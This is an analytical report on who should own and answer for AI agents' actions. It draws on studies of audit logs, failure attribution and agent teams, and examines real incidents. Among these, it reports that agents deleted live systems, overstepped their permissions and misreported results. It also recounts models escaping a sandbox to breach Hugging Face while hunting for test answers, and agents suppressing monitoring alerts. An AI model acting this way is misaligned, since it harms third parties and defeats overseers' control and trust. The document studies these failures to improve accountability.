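The operators made the accident worse, but no indicator in the control room showed them that the valves were closed. They also had to infer the water level from a separate tank, which stayed full. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems, wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

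Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they show that blame can fall on the nearest operator but not how often it does. In some of the incidents described earlier, it fell elsewhere. The SEC took action against Knight Capital rather than its technician, and a UK regulator fined TSB's chief information officer, who was far removed from hands-on operations. In both cases, the rules had already established who would answer. This suggests that naming a sufficiently senior owner early could protect the operator, because investigators could start with the owner instead.

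### Workers who explain decisions they didn't make

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management) about AI systems they used regularly. They found that the systems filled three roles.

In healthcare, the AI assisted doctors, for example by flagging a possible bleed on a scan, and the doctor made the final decision and answered for it. These doctors mostly wanted to know when the AI was likely to be wrong. One radiologist wanted a warning when scan quality or a mismatch with the AI's training data might limit the AI's performance.

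In finance the AI was an "arbiter" that approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the result. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer described two friends with very similar finances. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell the second that he didn't know why. Two branch managers said they knew from experience to treat a bankruptcy differently if it followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but the system gave them little means of recording such an exception.

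In the third role the AI acted as a manager, assigning shifts or recommending candidates, and staff had to justify themselves whenever they departed from its output. Someone visited one restaurant worker's branch every week to check that the staff were following the system.

The underlying problem, which Lee and colleagues call "accountability-authority asymmetry," is that workers remain accountable for an outcome after some or all of the authority to decide it has moved to the AI. It was clearest among the bankers. But the study drew each role almost entirely from one sector, so the bankers' complaints may reflect banking more than the arbiter role. The researchers also didn't interview the executives who bought the systems or the customers who received the decisions. Their definition of AI included systems that follow fixed rules, and most of what they studied was much simpler than an AI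 agent.

A longer field study found that this kind of accountability can make people's conduct worse. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, observed and interviewed staff in three organisations where AI had taken over decisions from experts. One was a large German bank, which in 2017 gave loan decisions to an AI tool that its loan consultants couldn't overrule. The tool printed a page of reasons for each refusal, but the consultants often found the reasons baffling. One consultant asked how someone with an above-average income and no debts could be in an "unstable financial situation".

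The consultants were afraid of looking redundant, so they turned the screen away from the customer and made up reasons, such as a new income threshold caused by inflation. One told a customer that his credit history must contain a problem, although the customer knew of no outstanding debts. Some customers left for other banks. Having a person present every decision had led to false explanations. If the retailer made its clerks explain refusals without showing them the agent's reasons, it could expect some of them to invent reasons too.

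At the second organisation, a plant-breeding company, the seed sorters couldn't overrule the AI either, because the machine sorted each seed as soon as it had assessed it. At first they also invented reasons, usually something about colour. But they dealt every week with the same supply chain managers, who complained that "colour" didn't help them decide where to send a batch. The sorters studied the machine's images, learned which patterns predicted late or uneven growth, and began to give explanations the managers could use with buyers. They also became responsible for validating the AI models when buyers complained, and their standing rose.

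Part of the difference came from what each group could learn. A loan customer typically came in once and went elsewhere if unconvinced, so the consultants rarely heard that their explanations had failed. At the third organisation, a consumer goods firm, recruiters openly showed managers the AI's scores and graphs, because those managers had never thought much of the recruiters' own judgment. Mayer and colleagues compared only three workplaces, which differed in many other ways, but their study suggests that an owner needs both some power over outcomes and a way to find out what they were.

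### Putting the agent on the organisation chart

Some companies now list AI agents on their organisation charts as if they were staff. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested how this affects the people who check the agents' work. They gave finance and human resources managers 20 minutes to find the errors in up to five draft documents. They randomly assigned each manager to be told that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The drafts were the same in every case.

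Across all 813 managers in the final analysis, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appeared only among managers whose own companies already listed AI agents on their charts. In that group, compared with managers who thought a tool had written the drafts:

- Managers with the AI employee scored about 16% lower on a combined measure of how many errors they caught and how many of their corrections were right.
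- The share who asked for another reviewer rose by 22 percentage points, from a base of 50%.
- The share of accountability they assigned to themselves fell by about 9 percentage points, and the share they assigned to the AI system rose by about 8.

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of the later magazine article, reports an 18% fall in errors found but does not mention that this result applies to only one group. In the first survey, 23% of managers had agents on their charts. If the share was similar in the experiment, the group had only about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. The shift in accountability was also only weakly significant.

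Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that in an organisation the extra requests would mean people "passing the buck" and making work for colleagues. This is only partly fair, because many of the managers were right to ask for help. The experiment paid them for requesting a reviewer when they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised them for requesting one when they had caught most. Managers in the affected group checked less well with the AI employee, but the share who made the right choice about requesting a reviewer rose by about 17 percentage points.

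Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing each agent with an explicitly accountable human owner. This is a reasonable precaution, but their experiment didn't test it, because every manager had the same job of reviewing and signing off the documents and only the description of the author changed. The results are a good reason not to call the refund agent a colleague, but they don't show whether the head of payments would prevent more bad refunds if her name were on them.

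### Judging people by their methods or their results

Psychologists have come closer to testing this, mostly in studies that didn't involve AI. According to RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias, but greater skill with AI did not reliably reduce it. This is the best direct support for the view that accountability makes people pay closer attention.

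Whether naming an owner improves conduct depends on the conditions. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. For example, a chief operating officer who reads the safety case on Friday, after the board has announced a Monday launch, meets neither condition.

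It also matters whether the audience judges the method or the result. In early experiments, judging the method worked better. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people who had backed a failing product put less new money into it if they expected to be judged on how they decided than if they expected to be judged on how the decision turned out. Someone judged on results has a stronger motive to persist in the hope that the first choice will succeed. In 2011, Bart de Langhe and colleagues found that judging the method led to better judgments in simple tasks, but the advantage disappeared in more complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others.

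In a larger study, reported in 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning or both. Those judged on accuracy forecast better than those judged on reasoning, and the gap widened over time. The forecasters judged on reasoning were better at sharing what they knew, and judging people on both kept some of the benefits of each.

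Feedback probably explains the disagreement. Forecasters who keep seeing how their predictions turn out can learn from them, but someone who makes a single investment decision in a laboratory can't. None of these three pieces of research involved overseeing an AI agent, so applying them to the retailer takes some guesswork. Still, they suggest that the unit of ownership should determine how the retailer judges the owner. With 3,000 refunds a day and regular sampling, the head of payments gets plenty of feedback, and the retailer can judge her largely on the error rate. The safety case is partly about rare, large losses, which could happen in a careful signatory's first month or not for years under a careless one. The retailer should therefore judge the chief operating officer mainly on how thoroughly the officer examined the argument. Policies and configurations fall in between, because their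 owners get quick feedback on common cases and very little on unusual ones.

### A test for fair ownership

These studies and accidents suggest four conditions that someone should meet before an organisation makes them an owner:

1. They can see what is happening in time to act. The operators at Three Mile Island couldn't.
2. They can change what causes it. The loan consultants had no say in how the AI tool decided.
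3. They can stop it without first persuading somebody else.
4. They have the time and budget to do all this. A reviewer with two minutes for each refund doesn't.

The organisation should apply the test to one thing at a time. Once the seed sorters had learned to read the images, they could fairly own the explanation of a batch, though not each sorting decision.

Suppose the retailer applies the test as things stood on the day the date format changed, before it had any of the safeguards discussed so far:

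| Person | See | Change | Stop | Time and budget | Can fairly own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service clerk | Batch totals, but not purchase dates | Which cases go to the agent | Only the clerk's own batches | Very little | Sending the right cases and reporting anything odd |
| Customer-service manager | What the clerks send | Clerks' training and instructions | All new batches | Enough to train clerks | The rules for choosing cases |
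| Finance manager | Refund totals, the next day | The refund policy | Only by withdrawing the policy | Enough to test the policy | The policy's wording and its foreseeable gaps |
| Engineering lead | Logs and tool outputs | The whole configuration | The agent | Enough for the agent itself | The missing date check |
| Head of payments | Money paid out, the next day | Nothing in the agent | Only through the engineering lead | Enough for new controls | Recovering the money, but not yet wrongful payments as a class |
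| Chief operating officer | What others report | Anything, by giving an order | The agent | Ample budget, little time | The decision to launch, and whether the others have the powers they need |

The table covers only the retailer's own staff. The engineering lead appears most responsible for that day, as the only person who could have seen the new dates, added a check and switched the agent off. The clerk appears least responsible, despite being the person closest to the loss and therefore the most likely to become the crumple zone.

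Making the head of payments the owner of wrongful payments would have been unfair that morning, but it becomes fair once the retailer gives her hourly figures and a way to halt the agent herself. Neither costs much. When someone fails the test, the retailer should therefore either give that person the missing power or move ownership to someone who already has it.

The test could reward people for staying ignorant. If the head of payments turned down the hourly figures, she could claim afterwards that she hadn't been able to see the problem. The retailer should therefore count any power she could have had by asking. If she asked and was refused, whoever refused her should answer for the consequences, much as a British officer who overrules a military duty holder's objection has to own that decision. UK regulators can consider the same facts under their "reasonable steps" test, but only after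 a breach, whereas the retailer can apply the four conditions before it appoints anyone.

### A study that would settle the dispute

The test identifies who can fairly be an owner, but not whether naming that person improves conduct. Any improvement might come entirely from the owner's powers. Companies' own records won't settle the question, because companies that name owners carefully probably also install better controls.

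A randomised trial could separate the two. Researchers would recruit many teams that each run a similar agent and divide them into four groups: those given a named owner with the powers in the test, a named owner without the powers, the powers without a named owner, and neither. With the companies' consent, the researchers would then plant a harmless fault in each agent, such as a changed date format in a set of dummy cases, and record whether the team caught it within a day. They would also count the near misses staff reported voluntarily, and ask outside investigators to read a file on each failure and decide who was to blame.

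If naming an owner focuses attention, teams with a named owner should catch more faults even when the owner has no extra powers. If it only supplies a scapegoat, those teams should catch no more faults than others and report fewer near misses, and investigators should blame the owner whether or not the owner could have prevented the failure.

The trial would have to be large. If 40% of teams without a named owner catch the fault and 60% of teams with one do, it would take about 190 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether naming an owner helps more when the owner also has the powers would take about 750 teams, assuming the extra benefit is also 20 percentage points. A single retailer couldn't run a trial that size, but a company that supplies agents to thousands of businesses could.

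## Can harm be traced to an owner through a chain of agents?

In the trial just described, the researchers would know where the fault was because they would plant it. After a real failure, somebody has to find the fault, and some units of ownership depend on that search much more than others.

If the retailer assigns ownership by task, it has to trace each bad refund to the clerk who passed on the case. If it assigns ownership by configuration, it has to find out which agent went wrong and which version was running. If it assigns ownership by policy, the owner can reasonably ask whether the rule was bad or the agent misapplied it. An owner of wrongful payments is accountable before anyone knows the cause. So is the person who signs a safety case, although the retailer can't tell whose sub-claim failed until it finds the cause.

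A company with poor records therefore has a practical reason to prefer ownership by outcome.

### What to record at each hand-over

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that nobody can hold an agent system accountable without being able to audit it. They list five questions that an auditor has to answer. When the sub-agent reports to the refund agent on an order, the retailer could record the following:

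| Auditor's question | What to record | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The request to the order-history tool and the full reply, including the purchase date as the tool sent it | The log shows a lookup but not its result |
| In what context? | Earlier attempts, refusals and approvals | A payment that the agent retried after a block looks like any other |
| Did it follow the policy? | Every fact the rule depends on, such as the order date, request date and amount | Nobody can check the 30-day rule |
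| Who was responsible? | Which agent asked for the work, which did it, their versions, and the clerk who opened the case | The trail stops at the sub-agent |
| Is the record trustworthy? | A digital signature, and a code that ties each entry to the one before | Someone could alter an entry without leaving a trace |

The policy row is easy to get wrong. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a fact missing from every relevant entry, nobody can determine from the record whether the agent obeyed the rule. If the retailer logs the finding "inside the refund window" but not the purchase date, nobody can use its log to check the 30-day rule, even if the log covers all 120,000 of the day's sub-decisions.

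The signature matters most when the person under suspicion also runs the log, as the engineering lead might. Signing the log after an incident doesn't help much, because someone could already have changed it.

Keeping such a record takes little time. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed entry. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Even if all 40 sub-decisions in a refund case were tool calls, the total delay would be about a third of a second.

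But Aegis mostly records which component carried out an action, not the full chain of delegation behind it, which the retailer needs to find an owner. The researchers also built the tools they tested, and they haven't yet shown a complete audit of a working system.

Researchers also tried to recover the chain without logs by hiding a statistical signal in each agent's text. When they removed all the agents' names, this method identified the right agent only 21% to 24% of the time. Other methods were right at most 4% of the time, but even the better result is too weak to justify firing anyone.

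### How much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how far back an auditor can trace responsibility. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions that the auditor can trace through the record from whatever carried out the action to the person who started the work. Attribution chain depth is the average number of components the auditor can identify before the trail stops, counting from the one that acted.

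Suppose four actions in a refund case matter for the policy. The log records that the main agent requested a date check, but not which of the day's 3,000 sub-agents received it.

| Action | Full chain | Length | Length recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the date check | Main agent, clerk | 2 | 2 |
| Read the order history | Order-history tool, sub-agent, main agent, clerk | 4 | 2 |
| Pay $80 | Payment tool, main agent, clerk | 3 | 3 |
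| Write to the customer | Email tool, main agent, clerk | 3 | 3 |

The auditor can recover three of the four chains in full, so attribution completeness is 75%. Chain depth is (2 + 2 + 3 + 3) ÷ 4, or 2.5, compared with 3 for a perfect record.

The same link is missing in every case, which makes the 75% score worse than it sounds. The auditor couldn't trace any of the day's order readings to a clerk, and the date errors happened in those readings. The retailer should therefore calculate completeness separately for each kind of action.

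The payment row has a worse problem, because its chain is complete yet leaves out the sub-agent. The sub-agent neither ordered nor made the payment, and only supplied the finding that the main agent relied on. An auditor who started from a bad refund would go from the payment tool to the main agent to the clerk, and never reach the misread date. For outcomes with several contributors, Nian and colleagues would replace the chain with a network that shows whose output influenced whose action. The retailer needs this even for an $80 refund, so each payment record should identify the findings it was based on.

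Small gaps also add up quickly in a long chain. If the system records each hand-over 95% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of recording every hand-over in a chain of ten. To record 95% of such chains in full, it would have to record each hand-over about 99.5% of the time.

This matters more for a single harm than for a repeated one. If each of the 600 bad refunds had involved ten hand-overs, about 360 complete chains would remain, more than enough to find a shared cause. But if a single $2,000 refund went to the wrong person after ten hand-overs, there would be a 40% chance that nobody could trace it.

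### How well software finds the faulty step

Even a complete log doesn't show which step caused a failure. Researchers have been building software to find that step, often testing it on Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the dataset contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best automated results at the time were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

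*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) explains that an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several such errors, the earliest counts. Finding the agent that made the error is easier than finding the step where it occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so software can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

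Results have improved much since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best result so far on the "Algorithm-Generated" part of Who&When. Its method found the right agent in 71.2% of failures and came within three steps of the decisive error in 84%. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% for the agent and 63.9% for the exact step on coding, maths and agentic tasks, but it used Who&When only as a separate test, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

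BLADE is the most relevant method for the refund agent because it examines hand-overs. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. BLADE first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on. It then checks whether the decision used that information faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.

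On 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and a successor dataset, BLADE had the best or joint-best step accuracy of eight methods. Its accuracy was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points higher than that of a model given the whole log. Knowing which steps were connected gave mixed results on its own, but adding the checks on how agents used the information raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four groups of runs where the researchers tested this.

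If the retailer used a tool that found the right agent 71% of the time, the tool would blame the wrong one in 29 failures out of 100. That is too many for deciding whom to punish, but the tool could still save an investigator time. Reading three steps either side of the suggested one means reading seven steps of a refund case rather than 40. (In a ten-step log, the same window would cover most of the run.)

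An organisation that gives every agent a different owner needs much more accurate tracing than one that gives a whole group of agents to one person. At the retailer, the engineering lead configured both the main agent and the sub-agent, so confusing the two wouldn't change who answers. If an outside company supplied the sub-agent, the same mistake could send a $48,000 claim to the wrong company.

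These methods also choose only among steps in the run. On the day the date format changed, the decisive step in each case was the sub-agent's misreading. No such method could have pointed to the date check that the engineering lead never installed, because its absence wasn't a step.

### Agents that must accept liability or stop

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests reducing the need for tracing by having liability follow the contracts between agents. If agent A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C's mistake costs A money, then A claims from B and B claims from C. B also checks C's work and sends A a signed statement of the result, so A doesn't have to inspect C directly.

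For long chains they add "liability firebreaks", which are points fixed in advance by contract. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

Suppose the refund agent passes its date checks to another company's agent, which accepts liability and then misreads 600 dates. Software can't pay the retailer $48,000, so the agent's acceptance matters only if a company has agreed to be bound by it.

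Tomašev and colleagues propose that the agent taking on the work post a bond, which it could lose if the other side successfully challenged the result. Some company would have to provide that money too. A $5,000 bond would cover 62 of the 600 bad refunds.

The company might not want to provide much more. If it charged 10 cents per check, it would earn $300 a day from the retailer, and one bad day would cost it 160 days of that revenue. It would probably raise its price, buy insurance or cap its liability, and a cap would leave the retailer with the rest of the loss.

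A capped firebreak is still useful because the two companies would have agreed in advance how to split a loss. The retailer would only have to show that the error came from the supplier's side, not which of the supplier's sub-agents misread the date. A firebreak between the retailer's main agent and its own sub-agent would make no financial difference, because the retailer pays either way.

Stopping at every hand-over to a sub-agent would bring back approval fatigue, because the clerks would get 3,000 requests a day. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore interrupt people mainly when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Neither would have seemed high for the $80 refunds, so the agent would have carried on.

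The firebreak is therefore more reliable at settling who pays for a loss than at preventing it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) similarly argues that liability in general matters mostly after the fact unless it leads to controls before an agent acts. One control it suggests is that the process proposing an action should never be its only approver and auditor. The date check that the retailer lacked would have been a control of this kind.

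### The agent that asked the wrong person

An agent that stops to get new authorization also has to know who can give it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and chat channels, and could run commands on their own virtual machines.

One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, told it a made-up password and asked it to keep it secret. She later asked Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and offered to reset the email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She agreed, and agreed again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its local email setup, and the man who ran Ash had to reinstall the setup by hand.

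Shapira and colleagues describe this as deleting the owner's entire mail server, but the email with the secret survived on the email provider's servers. Ash still reported that the secret was gone. An auditor should therefore take the record of an action from the system where it happened rather than from the agent's account.

Ash stopped twice to seek approval, but from a person who had no power to approve a reset. A signed delegation credential of the kind South and colleagues propose could have shown that she lacked this power, whereas a rule telling the agent to "ask a human" wouldn't have helped.

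The researchers could trace every step because they had the full conversation, but they didn't settle who was at fault. They list five candidates: the woman who made the request, the agent, the man who ran it without access controls, the developers of the framework that gave the agent unrestricted access to its machine, and the company that trained the model. Tracing can establish what each of them contributed, but not who is at fault unless someone has already decided what each one owns.

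The choice of unit changes who the owner is here. Ownership by task would point to the woman, since she gave Ash the job, although she had no right to. Ownership by configuration would point to the man who ran the agent, because he could have limited whose instructions it followed and which commands it could run. Ownership by configuration gives the more sensible answer, and the one that would lead to a repair.

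In another case, an outsider planted a link to an editable set of rules in one agent's memory, and that agent passed the link to a second agent. No one had asked it to share the link, so a record of the delegation chain would have missed this. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures are possible, so their study can't be used to estimate how common they are.

### When every agent does its own part

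Sometimes, unlike in the cases so far, there is no faulty step to find. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents in which each agent chose between services with limited capacity. The researchers gave the agents in a group either the same number or different numbers. Both conditions used the same numbers and prompts overall, and differed only in how these were grouped. In two of the models tested, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups with a shared number wasted more capacity. An auditor who read one agent's prompt and choice couldn't have found anything wrong.

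Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a more familiar problem, in which everyone assumes somebody else is checking. They asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

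The program had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't meet both. The test group of 100 patients included 28 with sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, which exceeds the $100,000 limit for the group. The agents had to choose how much safety to give up, and the researchers compared the teams' choices with those of a single agent.

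With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers used another model to analyse the agents' transcripts and find out why. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This is good evidence of diffusion of responsibility, but it doesn't prove the cause, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the behaviours.

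Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the score by 26 points over an ordinary team. Adding a safety document written by the manager raised the gain to 32 points.

This resembles the old rule that each row of a responsibility chart may have only one A, for "accountable". The lead received authority as well as a title, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of being named lead. But the coders who shared responsibility also had instructions to fix problems in other modules, which suggests giving the job to one agent mattered in itself.

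In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Naming a safety lead made almost no difference on its own (1.5 points). The lead and the document together gained 8.5 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on sepsis, had the smallest here, at 3 points. So a company can't assume that a team of agents that is safe on one task will be safe on another. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

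### When agents serve different people

Unlike the coders, who were working on one project, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) had users who wanted different things from a shared resource. The paper compared a team with a separate agent for each user to a single coordinator that served everybody, using five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. By default, each arrangement ran 20 times per scenario.

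The teams did worse in every setting, even when their agents could send each other messages:

| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Share of the best possible value, Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar, with patient details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked, GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
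| Group orders and bookings | One user's specific request honoured | About twice the team's rate | Varied by model |

The reasons differed. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. With group orders, one agent often completed the purchase before reading a message about what another user wanted. Somebody had sent that agent the request in at least 94% of completed orders and bookings, but the request had reached the agent's working context in time in only 47% to 67%.

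The right fix depended on the cause of the failure. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget, and teams of four or eight beat the coordinator when the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value. For group orders, letting only a lead check out worked no better than rerunning the failed orders. A rule in the ordering system that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages did help. With that rule, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 orders kept the user's request, compared with 46% on a plain rerun.

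Paliskara and colleagues used AI judges to label some of the agents' behaviour and didn't check those labels against human judgment. But they scored the outcomes in the table mechanically from the logs, so this weakness casts more doubt on the explanations for the gaps than on their size.

### Who could own what no agent caused

Suppose three departments of the retailer each run a refund agent, and all three share the limit that stops payments when the day's refunds are $10,000 above normal. A faulty batch of chairs causes a rush of legitimate furniture refunds. The limit stops all three agents, and customers with broken kettles have to wait for money the retailer owes them. Each agent followed its instructions, and whoever configured it can prove this.

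No single agent is faulty here, so the owner of the outcome class is the natural choice to answer for the harm. If the head of payments owns late refunds, she can pay the customers and give each department its own limit, which none of the three configuration owners could do alone. A safety-case signatory could share the work by requiring evidence about the three agents running together.

She would need figures for the group as well as for each agent. Both studies of teams compared them with a single agent, and she could do the same by giving one agent a sample of the cases. Based on the evidence from the sepsis task, she could also appoint an agent as safety lead, but she would still have to answer for what it missed.

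Ownership is harder to assign when the agents belong to different companies. In a group order, for example, the customers can't change the ordering system, but the company that runs it can block checkout until an agent has read its messages. That company is the best owner of losses that a platform rule could have prevented, and each user's company can own what its agent does within those rules. If the agents communicate by ordinary email, nobody runs the whole exchange, so the companies would have to agree by contract who answers for a loss that none of their agents caused alone.

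## Real incidents and a combined ownership register

The retailer and its misread dates are invented, so we also need to test the units of ownership on real incidents. In each of the three incidents below, a company's own agent did damage. We ask which owner could have prevented the damage, and which could have repaired it, if the agent had had one.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. He had worked with it for nine days, according to Fast Company's interview with Replit's chief executive, as quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Replit hosted both his app and its database.

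The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, along with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" after some queries came back empty. Because a model generated that reply, it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

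The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, wouldn't work. He tried one and got his data back, though Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

The agent's permissions explain more of the incident than its panic does. While working on the development version of the app, the agent could delete data from the production version, the one in real use. The freeze was an instruction not to use that access, and the agent still had it.

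Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, blamed the product, not the customer. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can't change the code. Fast Company attributed some of the risk to users, who may overestimate what coding agents can do. Many users probably do, but Lemkin's instructions were clear.

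### Amazon's misconfigured role

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had suffered two outages involving its own AI tools. In the more serious one, in December 2025, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used.

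Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broad permissions.

Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure what it may do (statement in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*). So either an engineer approved the deletion or somebody had configured Kiro to act without approval. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees described a looser arrangement, in which Amazon treated the tools as an extension of an operator.

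Amazon and the newspaper still disagree about the second outage. Amazon told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon, but Amazon did concede that there was one.

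Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same access could have done the same damage. But this makes "user error" a less complete explanation, because whoever set up the role had made that damage possible for every user and tool. The safeguards Amazon added in response, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, also suggest that the problem went well beyond one engineer's mistake.

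### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented case from the second half of 2026 is more serious because it harmed another company. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that the models were looking for the answers to an internal cybersecurity test.

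The models had no permission to do any of this. OpenAI said they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Many agents can run on one model, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that 700 agents took part, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company withheld details of these incidents (Smalley (2026),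 in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on these claims.

OpenAI attributes the break-in to "misaligned model activity", meaning that the agents acted against its instructions or goals. Its spokesman said the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Other companies' disclosures partly support this. Within about two weeks, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta reported that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test. But if every laboratory knows about the problem, each of them should plan for it.

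OpenAI says it has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. In October it reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. An owner who relies on those alerts could therefore think nothing is wrong when an agent has suppressed them.

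### Who could have prevented or repaired the damage

The answers below are judgments made with hindsight from public accounts.

| Owner of | Replit | Amazon | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single decision | Neither, because the agent didn't ask | Prevent: a second engineer could have refused the change | Neither, because the agents acted on their own |
| The task | Repair: Lemkin ran the rollback | Perhaps prevent: the engineer could have given Kiro less access | Neither, unless someone was watching the test |
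| The standing policy | Neither: the freeze was clear, but nothing enforced it | Prevent: a rule requiring peer review | Neither: a written rule wouldn't have held the agents |
| The configuration | Prevent: separate the two databases | Prevent: narrow the role | Perhaps prevent: isolate the test better, though one flaw was unknown |
| The outcome class | Both: pay for the separation and keep tested backups | Both: limit deletions by any tool and restore the service | Repair: warn Hugging Face and cover its costs |
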